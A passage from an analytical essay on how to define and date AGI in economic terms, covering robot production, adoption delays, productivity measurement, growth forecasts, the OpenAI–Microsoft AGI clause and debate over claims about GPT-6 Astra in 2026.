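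But that rate applies to an economy that is already automated. Binder expects that, starting from today's factories, electricity generation would take about four years to double and robot production would take a few years to reach tens of millions. He also expects investors to bid up the prices of the machine tools for making robots at first, because those tools are scarce. Even on this optimistic account, it would take years to build enough machines for AGI to do most physical work.

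Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. He notes that Waymo has working self-driving software but still needs years to build up its fleet and get regulatory approval. He also doubts that AI would have all the knowledge it needed. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of what the workers know is unwritten.

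Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this unwritten knowledge because automating chip production is so profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. She also expects companies to automate physical and office work at the same time, so much of the machinery would already exist when AI became able to do everything. This is her best argument for a short delay, and anyone can check it by counting the useful robots that factories make before then. Lee says a rapid rise in that number would change his mind.

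There is also dispute over how much the last few tasks left to people would limit production. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Lee's example of a mine in Chile shows that freed workers may be in the wrong place or lack the right skills. If the mine needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile and know the job, so an unemployed accountant in Ohio would be little help.

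Binder expects a state or country that banned the robots to lose the business to its neighbours. That is a good reason to think somebody would build them, but waiting for American permits may still delay a contract about work in the United States.

*The industrial explosion* describes a quicker first stage, in which AI directs human labourers and raises physical output tenfold within a few years. This could make a country much richer, but it wouldn't count as AGI under a definition that requires machines to do the physical tasks themselves.

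### Putting capacity into a definition

A forecast of what AI can do should say that a demonstration is enough, so that a shortage of memory chips doesn't change the answer. A contract tied to economic effects could instead say:

> "Within 12 months of an order, and at the agreed cost, the developer must be able to supply enough capacity to do 10% of the hours that people in the United States spent on each listed task in 2025, for all the tasks at once."

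Without the words "for all the tasks at once", a developer could count the same chips towards every task. The 10% figure is a compromise that rules out a demonstration system nobody else can use, but doesn't make the parties wait for 50 million robots. If the list includes physical tasks, even this clause could delay the date by several years.

### Production without people

A much stricter standard requires AI to sustain its whole supply chain. In January 2026, Cotra proposed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence to replace AGI as a milestone with a "self-sufficient AI population". This is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants and robots, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. They would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the chips and build the facilities to house them. She chose this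 standard because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AI that killed everyone before meeting it would also destroy itself.

Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

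Self-sufficiency is a poor substitute for an economic definition, because AI could meet either standard without meeting the other. Machines that ran every mine and chip factory might still be bad at teaching children or cutting hair. AI could also do 95% of paid work and still fail Cotra's test of self-sufficiency because a few thousand people kept the power stations running.

Another post in Planned Obsolescence divides the path to full automation into three stages, according to how much output an industry would lose without its people. At "adequacy", machines alone can produce something, however little. At "parity", losing the AI would cut output more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 chips a day, but would make 50 without its people and 400 without its AI. It has reached adequacy but not parity, because losing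 the people would cut output by 950 chips a day and losing the AI would cut it by 600.

These stages are hard to verify because nobody will send all the workers home from a chip factory to test whether it can run without them. A more practical measure is the number of people the AI supply chain still needs. Cotra guesses that it is now tens of millions, and she would like someone to map the whole chain and track how that number falls.

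## Allowing for the time organisations take to change

A capable AI system with plenty of chips does no work until an organisation puts it to use. Suppose an insurance company employs 400 people to settle claims for damage to houses, and a test shows that an AI system settles them just as well. The company has at least five things to do before the system can take over.

1. Give it access and context. The system needs the claim files, the policies and permission to make payments. It also needs to know things that nobody has written down, such as which local builder always quotes double.
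2. Redesign the workflow. Each supervisor now approves about 15 large claims a day. If the system prepares 1,500 a day, the company needs a different approval rule, or the claims will pile up on the supervisors' desks.
3. Check the output. The company might review every decision at first and only a sample later, but somebody has to decide when the sample is safe.
4. Assign liability. If the system wrongly rejects a claim and a family spends the winter in a hotel, the contract has to say whether the insurer or the developer pays.
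5. Meet licensing rules. Where the law requires a licensed adjuster to decide a claim, the company has to keep one involved or wait for the law to change.

Some of these steps can overlap. Say access takes three months, the redesign six, and a trial with full checking another six, while lawyers negotiate the contract. The company is ready after 15 months. But if it needs a new licensing law that takes three years, it has to wait three years however good its engineers are.

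The time organisations take to change affects the date of AGI only if the definition requires systems to be doing the work, not just able to do it. Under such a definition, that time could account for most of the wait.

### How factories took up electricity

The best-known precedent is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David (1990) compared with the slow spread of computers. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that American manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. At that time, a factory had one large steam engine or water wheel, which turned iron shafts under the ceiling. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts and belts turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

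At first, factory owners replaced only the engine. A textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, put electric motors in the basement beside the old engines and connected them to the same shafts. One motor drove 1,200 looms. Later factories used "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a few related machines. The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy shafts overhead, so owners could put up light, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order the work required.

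| Year | Use of electric motors in American factories |
|---|---|
| 1883 | Probably the first use to drive machinery |
| 1900 | Less than 5% of mechanical drive |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

David, quoted in Pethokoukis (2023), *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, attributes the slow pace of factory electrification mainly to the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Architects and engineers also had to work out new designs for many kinds of factory in many places. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that electrification gained real momentum only after 1914–17, when the price of electricity from regional utilities fell substantially.

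Productivity in American manufacturing, measured as output relative to labour and capital together, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Electricity was only part of the reason. The end of mass immigration from Europe had also made labour much more expensive, which David and Wright think pushed employers to organise it better.

Someone defining "the electric factory" would have had the same choice as someone defining AGI. A definition based on capability would put its arrival in the 1880s, and one that required electricity to supply half of all factory power would put it around 1919.

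AI should spread faster than that through office work, because an insurer can adopt it without rebuilding its offices. But the insurer's old software, job descriptions and approval rules may slow the change, as the shafts and belts did in the mills.

### Why productivity figures can mislead

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, argue that AI will not have its full effects until further inventions are made, people learn new skills and firms change how they are organised. These adjustments are a kind of intangible investment. If a firm spends a year retraining its staff, its accounts mostly show a cost, rather than the asset they would show if it had bought a machine.

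Official statistics therefore understate the benefits of a new technology at first and overstate them later. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) names this pattern after the shape of its graph. Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units of output a year. The firm moves ten of them to reorganising its work around AI, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity falls by 10%, although the firm is building something valuable. When the ten return to their old jobs, output rises to 130. The figures now show growth of 44% (from 90 to 130), but the firm is only 30% more productive than before the reorganisation.

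Adjusting for intangible investment can make a large difference to measured productivity. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted American data for intangible investment connected with computer hardware and software, the level of productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official one.

A good reason not to tie a definition of AGI to official productivity growth is that the figures could fall while firms were adopting AI quickly, and later rise by more than AI had contributed. Counting the hours of work that AI systems have taken over would be a more direct measure, but somebody would have to collect the data.

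### What happened when programmers adopted AI

Software companies are a good place to look for early effects because so many programmers use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which more than 70% of developers said they used it every day. Such figures don't measure how much more people get done with the tools.

He and colleagues studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. It put no limit on how much AI its developers could use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

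By April 2026, the number of pull requests per active developer had reached 2.09 times its level in early 2025, but not all of that increase came from AI. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues measured how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

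The gain grew with practice. In a separate month-by-month analysis, three months after a developer started using AI, output was about 1.5 times its earlier level, and after nine months it was about twice the earlier level. Starting to use AI raised output by about 44% in collections of code created since 2022 but only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. This looks like the difference between new and old factories in the 1920s, although the newer code also used more modern technology.

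Reviewing the code became the difficult part. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also wrote comments less often. Developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes than before, which suggests that quality didn't drop suddenly, but that measure wouldn't detect slower kinds of damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

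The company had almost ideal conditions, and He and colleagues think its results are closer to an upper limit than to an industry average. They also measured changes to code, which customers don't buy. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work beyond that stage for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier.

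| Measure of output | Increase after adopting all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

Finished software is worth little if nobody uses it. Demirer and colleagues studied four marketplaces for apps, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps appeared overall from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The apps may have been poor, or customers may need longer to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where the benefits could be larger.

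### How bottlenecks limit the gain

If AI speeds up only part of a process, the rest of the process limits the gain:

largest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the time that remains

Suppose a company's staff spend ten hours on each claim. If AI does nine of those hours of work instantly, one hour remains and the same staff can settle ten times as many claims. If AI does seven, three hours remain and they can settle only 3.3 times as many. Raising AI's share of the work from 90% to 99% would multiply output by ten again. A definition of AGI that requires "most" tasks can therefore imply very different economic effects from one that requires "every" task.

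By the same arithmetic, we would expect a 30% rise in software releases if AI had cut the time a release takes by 23%. That is a small cut for tools that multiplied the amount of code many times over.

The formula assumes that people still have to do the remaining work at the old speed. Economists describe how far one input can replace another by the "elasticity of substitution". At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity between AI's output and human effort at the next stage of software production is 0.25, which is low. With equal weights on the two inputs, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

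output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, and code rises to 2.8 while human effort stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Unlimited code would raise it to 1.26. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the example shows why writing even more code might add very little.

Research on "weak links", including work by Jones and Tonetti, applies this reasoning to whole economies. As long as the economy also needs tasks that people do, fully automating the other tasks raises output by only a limited amount. Gans and Goldfarb study "O-ring" production, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, in which a fault in one step reduces the value of all the others. Suppose a product's value is $100 multiplied by the quality of each of its two steps. If the steps score 0.8 and 0.5, the product is worth $40. If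 AI does the first step perfectly, the value rises only to $50. The person doing the second step now matters more, because raising its quality from 0.5 to 0.6 adds $10 instead of $8.

### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

Some people conclude from this history that AGI will not be a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, whose first test left no doubt that it worked and whose use soon helped to end a war. They expect AGI to have no such clear threshold or immediate effect. A definition has to describe what the system can do, but people care about AGI because of its economic effects. Those depend on new products, trained staff, reorganised firms and changes in the law, and with electricity and computers such changes took decades. On this view, an announcement that AGI had arrived would give nobody a reason to act, and people could recognise AGI only in retrospect.

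This is convincing about the first few months. The insurer would have the same 400 employees on the morning after the announcement, and the same licensing law. But an announcement can matter a great deal to anyone whose contract depends on it, and they can't wait for historians to decide. They could name two dates, one for capability and one for use. The second might read:

> The deployment date is the end of the first 12-month period in which AI systems did at least half of the listed work, measured by the hours people would have needed for it in 2025. Time people spent checking or correcting the work does not count as work done by AI.

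The comparison with electricity also has a weakness, because a system that could do any office job could plan its own introduction, rewrite the old software and train the staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself.

A firm might not need much redesign to use an AI system that was a true substitute for a worker. An insurer can hire 50 new claims handlers without changing how it works. It gives them a password and a manual, and they ask their colleagues about the rest. The AI system could join in the same way. This is a strong reply to the argument from redesign, but it doesn't deal with liability or licensing, since the law may treat a new employee and a machine differently. A system that only fills existing jobs would also be subject to the firm's existing delays, so it may be much cheaper than the people it replaces without making the firm much faster.

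### Cunningham's calculation

Tom Cunningham, who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *Taking AGI Literally* that slow adoption would hardly matter. The piece is a draft, and he asks readers to point out missing arguments. He defines AGI as the ability to do every task that any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. He then supposes that potential output, what the economy could produce if everyone made full use of AI, doubles every year.

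To allow for delay, he assumes that actual output takes 20 years to close half of any gap between itself and potential output. This means closing about 3.5% of the gap each year:

output this year = output last year + 3.5% × (potential this year − output last year)

| Year | Potential output | Actual output | Growth in actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.14 | 10% |
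| 3 | 8 | 1.38 | 21% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.89 | 37% |
| 5 | 32 | 2.94 | 56% |

Output nearly triples in five years, although the economy is still using less than a tenth of its potential. Cunningham says only that output would be "well above" double by then, and that it would roughly double every year afterwards. That is slightly too fast, since his assumptions imply growth of 73% in the sixth year and 85% in the seventh.

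The result depends on when in the year firms respond. If each year they close 3.5% of the gap that existed at the start of that year, output reaches only 1.89 after five years. This timing delays the result by exactly one year, so it doesn't affect the argument much.

The assumption about potential output matters more. Cunningham starts with 100 million AI workers, roughly the number of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 that he expects in 2030, and doubles that number every year. He treats each as equal to one person and puts them all in the United States. But his definition includes physical work, so factories would have to build robots as fast as chips. The total number of workers, including humans, also wouldn't double each year at first. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so adding 100 million AI workers and then doubling them five times would raise the total from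 270 million to about 3.4 billion, a 12-fold increase rather than the 32-fold increase from doubling the whole workforce five times.

More workers also need more equipment. In the standard model that Cunningham uses, labour receives two thirds of income, so doubling labour alone raises output by 59% (2 to the power of ⅔). He writes one third in his draft, which understates his case. He expects equipment to grow too, until output is doubling every year. If potential output grew by 59% a year throughout the five years, actual output would reach 1.66 times its starting level, which is still growth of nearly 11% a year.

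Adoption may also start more slowly than Cunningham assumes. If factories had switched to electricity at a steady 3.5% of the remainder each year from 1883, motors would have supplied about 45% of their power by 1900. The real figure was under 5%, which corresponds to about 0.3% a year. At that rate, the economy he describes would grow by only 17% in five years, but its output would be 2.5 times the starting level after eight years and four times after nine. The best part of his argument is that even very slow adoption delays the boom by only three or four years, as long as potential output keeps doubling.

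His formula also assumes, less obviously, that an economy that has partly adopted AI gets a proportional share of the benefit. Bottlenecks could make the benefit smaller. At 3.5% a year, organisations would have changed about 16% of their work after five years. Suppose that this work now takes no human time, the other 84% takes as much as before, and the economy needs both kinds of work. Output could then rise by a factor of only about 1.2 (1 ÷ 0.84), however high potential output is.

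| Assumptions | Output after five years |
|---|---|
| Potential doubles, 3.5% of the gap closes a year | 2.94 |
| The same, with the gap measured at the start of the year | 1.89 |
| Potential grows by 59% a year | 1.66 |
| Potential doubles, 0.3% of the gap closes a year | 1.17 |
| Work that hasn't changed limits the rest | 1.20 |

Cunningham replies to the weak-link papers that AI and human labour are interchangeable in his example, so any bottleneck would mean that AGI had not yet arrived. That is a good answer if the bottleneck is a task that AI can't do, but not if it is a firm that hasn't adopted AI or a law that forbids adoption. He says regulation would have to hold output very far below its potential, and people would have strong incentives to evade it or leave.

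A better reply would be that new firms can avoid the old ones. In the 1920s, much of the gain came from new factories designed for electricity. A new insurer with only AI employees would have no old workflow to redesign. If its suppliers were also new firms, the unchanged 84% of the economy would not hold it back much. Cunningham's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how quickly such firms could start, find customers and get licences.

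### What economists expect

Most economists expect much smaller effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents first forecast American economic growth taking everything into account, then made separate forecasts assuming slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030.

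In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can outdo all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people. According to the instructions, the scenarios described what AI could do, and regulation or practical difficulties might delay its use. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance.

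| Group | Growth a year, 2025–29 | With rapid AI progress | Growth a year, 2045–49 | With rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

These figures are each group's medians. The economists also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 in the rapid scenario. The sample is small given that Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and the economists who took part were younger and less often cited than the invited economists overall. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and location made little difference.

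Cunningham finds the growth forecasts hard to believe. He calculates that experts expect rapid progress to add about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth compared with slow progress, although the rapid scenario resembles his definition of AGI and leaves another 20 years for AI to improve. Some people have told him they gave moderate forecasts because AGI could either raise or lower output. He replies that they should have given a much wider range, with a lower bottom end, but the bottom end was higher with rapid progress. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for 2025–29, the 10th to 90th percentile range was 0.7% to 4.6% with everything taken into account and 1.2% to 6.4% with rapid progress.

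He is right about the range, but "most" tasks is a weaker condition than the "every" in his own definition. Suppose AI can do 70% of all work from 2030, and organisations have adopted it for half of that by 2050. AI then does 35% of the work. If the remaining 65% still limits output, output is 1.54 times what it would have been without AI, which adds about 2.2 percentage points a year over 20 years. The AI experts' two forecasts for 2045–49 differ by a similar amount, 2.3 points, while the economists' differ by only one point. Even if AI could do all work, adopting it for half by 2050 would only double output on these assumptions, adding about 3.5 points a year.

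So the forecasts are not absurd for people who expect slow adoption and strong bottlenecks. But the calculation leaves out any effect of AI on research. Cunningham expects that a huge increase in research effort will also speed up productivity growth. The calculation also assumes that firms run by AI will keep depending on firms that aren't.

Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about the economic effects of AI mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. But Karger and colleagues found that most of the variation in their experts' long-run forecasts came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Two people could therefore agree on the date of AGI, defined by capability, and still disagree about whether growth afterwards would be 3% or 30%.

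## Judging a claim that AGI has arrived

Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI from 2019 onwards, and for several years, under their agreement, what each company owned and owed would change once AGI existed. The two companies tried several ways of deciding whether AGI had arrived, then apparently gave up.

### The clause in the OpenAI–Microsoft agreement

In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI, as Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, and Microsoft reportedly feared it would do so prematurely.

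The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had added a financial test. AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This favoured Microsoft, because OpenAI couldn't declare AGI under the agreement until its investors could expect their full return.

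Profit is a poor measure of what a system can do. The reported wording refers to an ability to generate profit, so a judge would have had to forecast earnings, which depend heavily on competitors. If four companies sold systems that could do every job, they might cut prices until none of them made $100 billion. A popular enough phone could make that much even though it can't do a person's job.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that if OpenAI declared it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim (OpenAI, 2025). The panel's confirmation would have ended the revenue-sharing arrangement and Microsoft's exclusive rights. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise have ended in 2030. If OpenAI owed Microsoft 10% of revenues of $50 billion a year, it would have saved $5 billion for each year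 sooner that the payments ended.

Microsoft had one reason to want OpenAI to declare AGI: a declaration would end limits on the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology. But those limits were far above what anyone then used to train a model, so they probably mattered much less than the payments.

Outsiders couldn't tell what the panel would have to decide. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that the companies had not disclosed the panel's members, its criteria or the definition. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft confirming that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but it did not give the definition either. The panel might have had to apply the charter's sentence, the $100 billion profit test or something else. It would need experts who can test a system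 on paid work to apply the charter's sentence, but people who can value a business to apply the profit test.

Two months later the companies stopped making their contract depend on whether AGI had arrived. Under an amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and The Verge concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied, and OpenAI's president later said that the term no longer triggered anything in the contract. OpenAI ended Microsoft's exclusivity without having to prove that it had built AGI, and Microsoft secured payments that a finding of AGI could no longer end early.

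| Version | Question for the judge | Judge | Effect of a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 licence | Is the technology still "pre-AGI"? | OpenAI | Microsoft loses its commercial rights |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | Can the systems generate about $100 billion in profit? | OpenAI | Microsoft loses its commercial rights |
| October 2025 | Is OpenAI's declaration correct, under an undisclosed definition? | Expert panel | Revenue sharing, exclusivity and access to research methods end |
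| April 2026 | None | Nobody | None |

### What Brockman said about Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 129 days after the amendment. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

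Brockman was more guarded when reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack's account, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials made no formal claim either.

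In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman said that the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be Astra, the model before it or the one after, so he did not always single out Astra. At the briefing he predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI to about this time. No test of Astra could refute that prediction today, because it is about what people will think later.

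Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and wrote on 7 September that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI, so Huang is not a neutral judge. Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

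The timing invites suspicion, since OpenAI now had nothing to lose by making a claim that would once have gone to an expert panel. Tech Trenches, a newsletter by a software developer, sets out the sequence of dates but says it doesn't show a motive. That seems fair, since Brockman may simply have been impressed by the model.

### The evidence OpenAI offered

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with scores of 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws. The results are impressive, but few people do anything like these tasks for a living.

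Astra's scores were lower on tests closer to office work. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. On AutomationBench, Astra scored 41.4%, which is about three times Sol's 13.3% but still leaves most of the test undone. The announcement also includes praise from customers. According to OpenAI, the legal software company Harvey found that Astra approached legal work like "a discerning lawyer". Such testimonials are weak evidence because a company chooses which ones to print.

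Tech Trenches found no GDPval score in either the announcement or the system card (the accompanying safety document) for a model that OpenAI's president linked to AGI. GDPval is OpenAI's own test of professional work. Readers might have expected a score for such a model, since OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its GDPval comparisons.

Cost is a poor explanation for OpenAI leaving the test out. Repeating the original procedure, with 220 tasks, three attempts at each and three graders per attempt, would take 1,980 comparisons of just over an hour each. That is around 2,000 hours of expert time, which a company that trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips can afford. OpenAI may have thought the test too close to its ceiling to be useful, or the result may have been disappointing.

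Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked well below Sol on GDPval-AA v2, but that ranking only compares models with each other. As Tech Trenches says, neither the missing score nor a high one could settle whether AGI has arrived.

Some of the published figures also changed. Live Science reports that a draft sent to journalists gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, and that after the launch OpenAI changed Astra's rate of invented facts from 4.2% to 2.0% and back again. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford University, attribute the changes to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests with small changes to get the best score. The differences are too small to affect a judgement about AGI, but a contract should specify in advance how many runs count.

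### How critics and supporters replied

Much of the argument that followed was about different definitions of AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, and such failures would rule out AGI under definitions that require all human cognitive abilities. They matter less under an economic definition, which covers only the tasks people do for work, though failing at a trivial task can still prevent Astra from doing a job that depends on it.

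Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against. She asks which humans it has to beat, at which tasks, and with which tools. These are good questions, and Brockman answered none of them, but a contract could specify the answers.

For *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser interviewed several people who have worked on general AI for much longer. Ben Goertzel said that Astra is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Astra's speed would count in its favour under the charter if "outperform" includes speed. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would need to read far less than today's models do, which is close to Chollet's view.

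Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years ago, with the first large language models. He regards generality as separate from skill, and people could ask these models to do an open-ended range of things even though they were barely articulate. His position is coherent, but it makes AGI a much smaller event than the charter does, because a system can be general in his sense and still too unreliable for anyone to employ. The investment firm Sequoia Capital also announced early in 2026 that AGI was here, while conceding that the definition was elusive. *Well, That Happened Fast*, by Tree of Woe, quotes the passage.

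The critic Gary Marcus answered Huang with a test he had proposed with Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy. According to AGI Society, it consists of ten very different tasks, and success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. The numerical pass mark avoids arguments about what "most" means, but ten tasks are far too few to represent the economy.

ARC Prize, whose test supplied OpenAI's most quoted score, declined to call Astra AGI.

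By late November the most striking claims were about research. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, during a ten-day run of results. If the proof holds up, it would be historic but would add little to the share of paid work that AI can do. VentureBeat also says that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, which matters in judging whether the systems are "highly autonomous".

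AGI Society also points out that such results may come from a different system than the one being judged. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra had produced its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had helped to check it. Under a definition that requires one commercially available system, the unreleased model's work can't be counted as Astra's.

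### Astra under lenient and strict settings

The table shows how Astra fares under lenient and strict settings for the six choices that anyone writing an economic definition has to make. The lenient settings are the easiest to meet that someone could reasonably defend, and the strict ones come from the more demanding definitions and clauses discussed earlier.

| Choice | What is known | What is missing | Lenient setting and verdict | Strict setting and verdict |
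|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of tasks | Astra works in browsers, spreadsheets, code and design software | Results for an agreed list of occupations | Most computer work: plausible, not shown | Most paid work, including physical work: not met |
| Standard | 41.4% on AutomationBench; 4.8% of attempts on the DAYJOB tax test | Comparison with named groups of workers | As good as a typical worker on most tasks, with a person checking: open | 90th percentile in every office occupation: almost certainly not met |
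| Training allowed | Astra mastered unfamiliar games | A record of the jobs OpenAI trained it for | Any affordable training, any number of systems: plausible for common work | One system with no training for the job: unknown |
| Test evidence | OpenAI's scores and some independent tests | Human-graded results on a private, broad sample of work | Strong published scores: met | Independent tests of whole jobs: not met |
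| Capacity | OpenAI sells access to Astra | How much work it could do at once | On sale: met | 10% of the hours on every listed task at once: unknown for office work, not met for physical work |
| Use in the economy | The first customers got access in September 2026 | Hours of work that AI has taken over | Not required | AI does half of all listed work for a year: not met |

Under a strict reading, the verdict on the list of tasks depends on physical work, which Astra can't do because it has no body. Jobs that people can do entirely from home account for less than half of American wages. Someone could raise the share above half by also counting the thinking in physical jobs, as Davidson does, but would then have to show that Astra can do the thinking of a plumber or a nurse.

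For computer work alone, the evidence conflicts. GPT-5.5's GDPval score suggests that a model can already match professionals on most self-contained tasks. Yet Astra, a newer model, failed nearly all its attempts at the DAYJOB tax assignments. The answer depends on how much office work resembles each test, which nobody has measured well.

Cost is less of an obstacle. Live Science gives Astra's price as $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times Sol's. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens for a day of human work on software tasks. If Astra used as many tokens, all billed at the output price, a day of work would cost between $40 and $400, compared with $320 for a person earning $40 an hour. Even the higher figure is well within the LEAP panel's limit of five times the human cost. The calculation leaves out failed attempts and checking the work.

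Brockman offered some evidence on training. He told Stratechery that the written instructions OpenAI had painstakingly built up for its models now often make Astra perform worse, because it finds better methods by itself. He also thinks it doesn't matter whether a model learns by changing its weights or by keeping notes. That is surely right for an employer, provided that the notes work. But he gave no figures, and a company's remark about its own office is much weaker evidence than a test in another company's office.

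He described OpenAI as short of computing power. The strict setting requires enough capacity to supply a tenth of the hours for every task at once, and no published number would settle whether Astra meets that requirement.

The public evidence supports the claims that Astra can do many office tasks and that customers can buy it. It doesn't establish whether Astra can do most computer work as well as typical workers. Astra doesn't meet the charter's definition if physical work counts, and it almost certainly doesn't meet the LEAP panel's. Brockman could still be right about how people will remember September 2026, because they may adopt a looser definition than either of these.

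### Whether to keep the term

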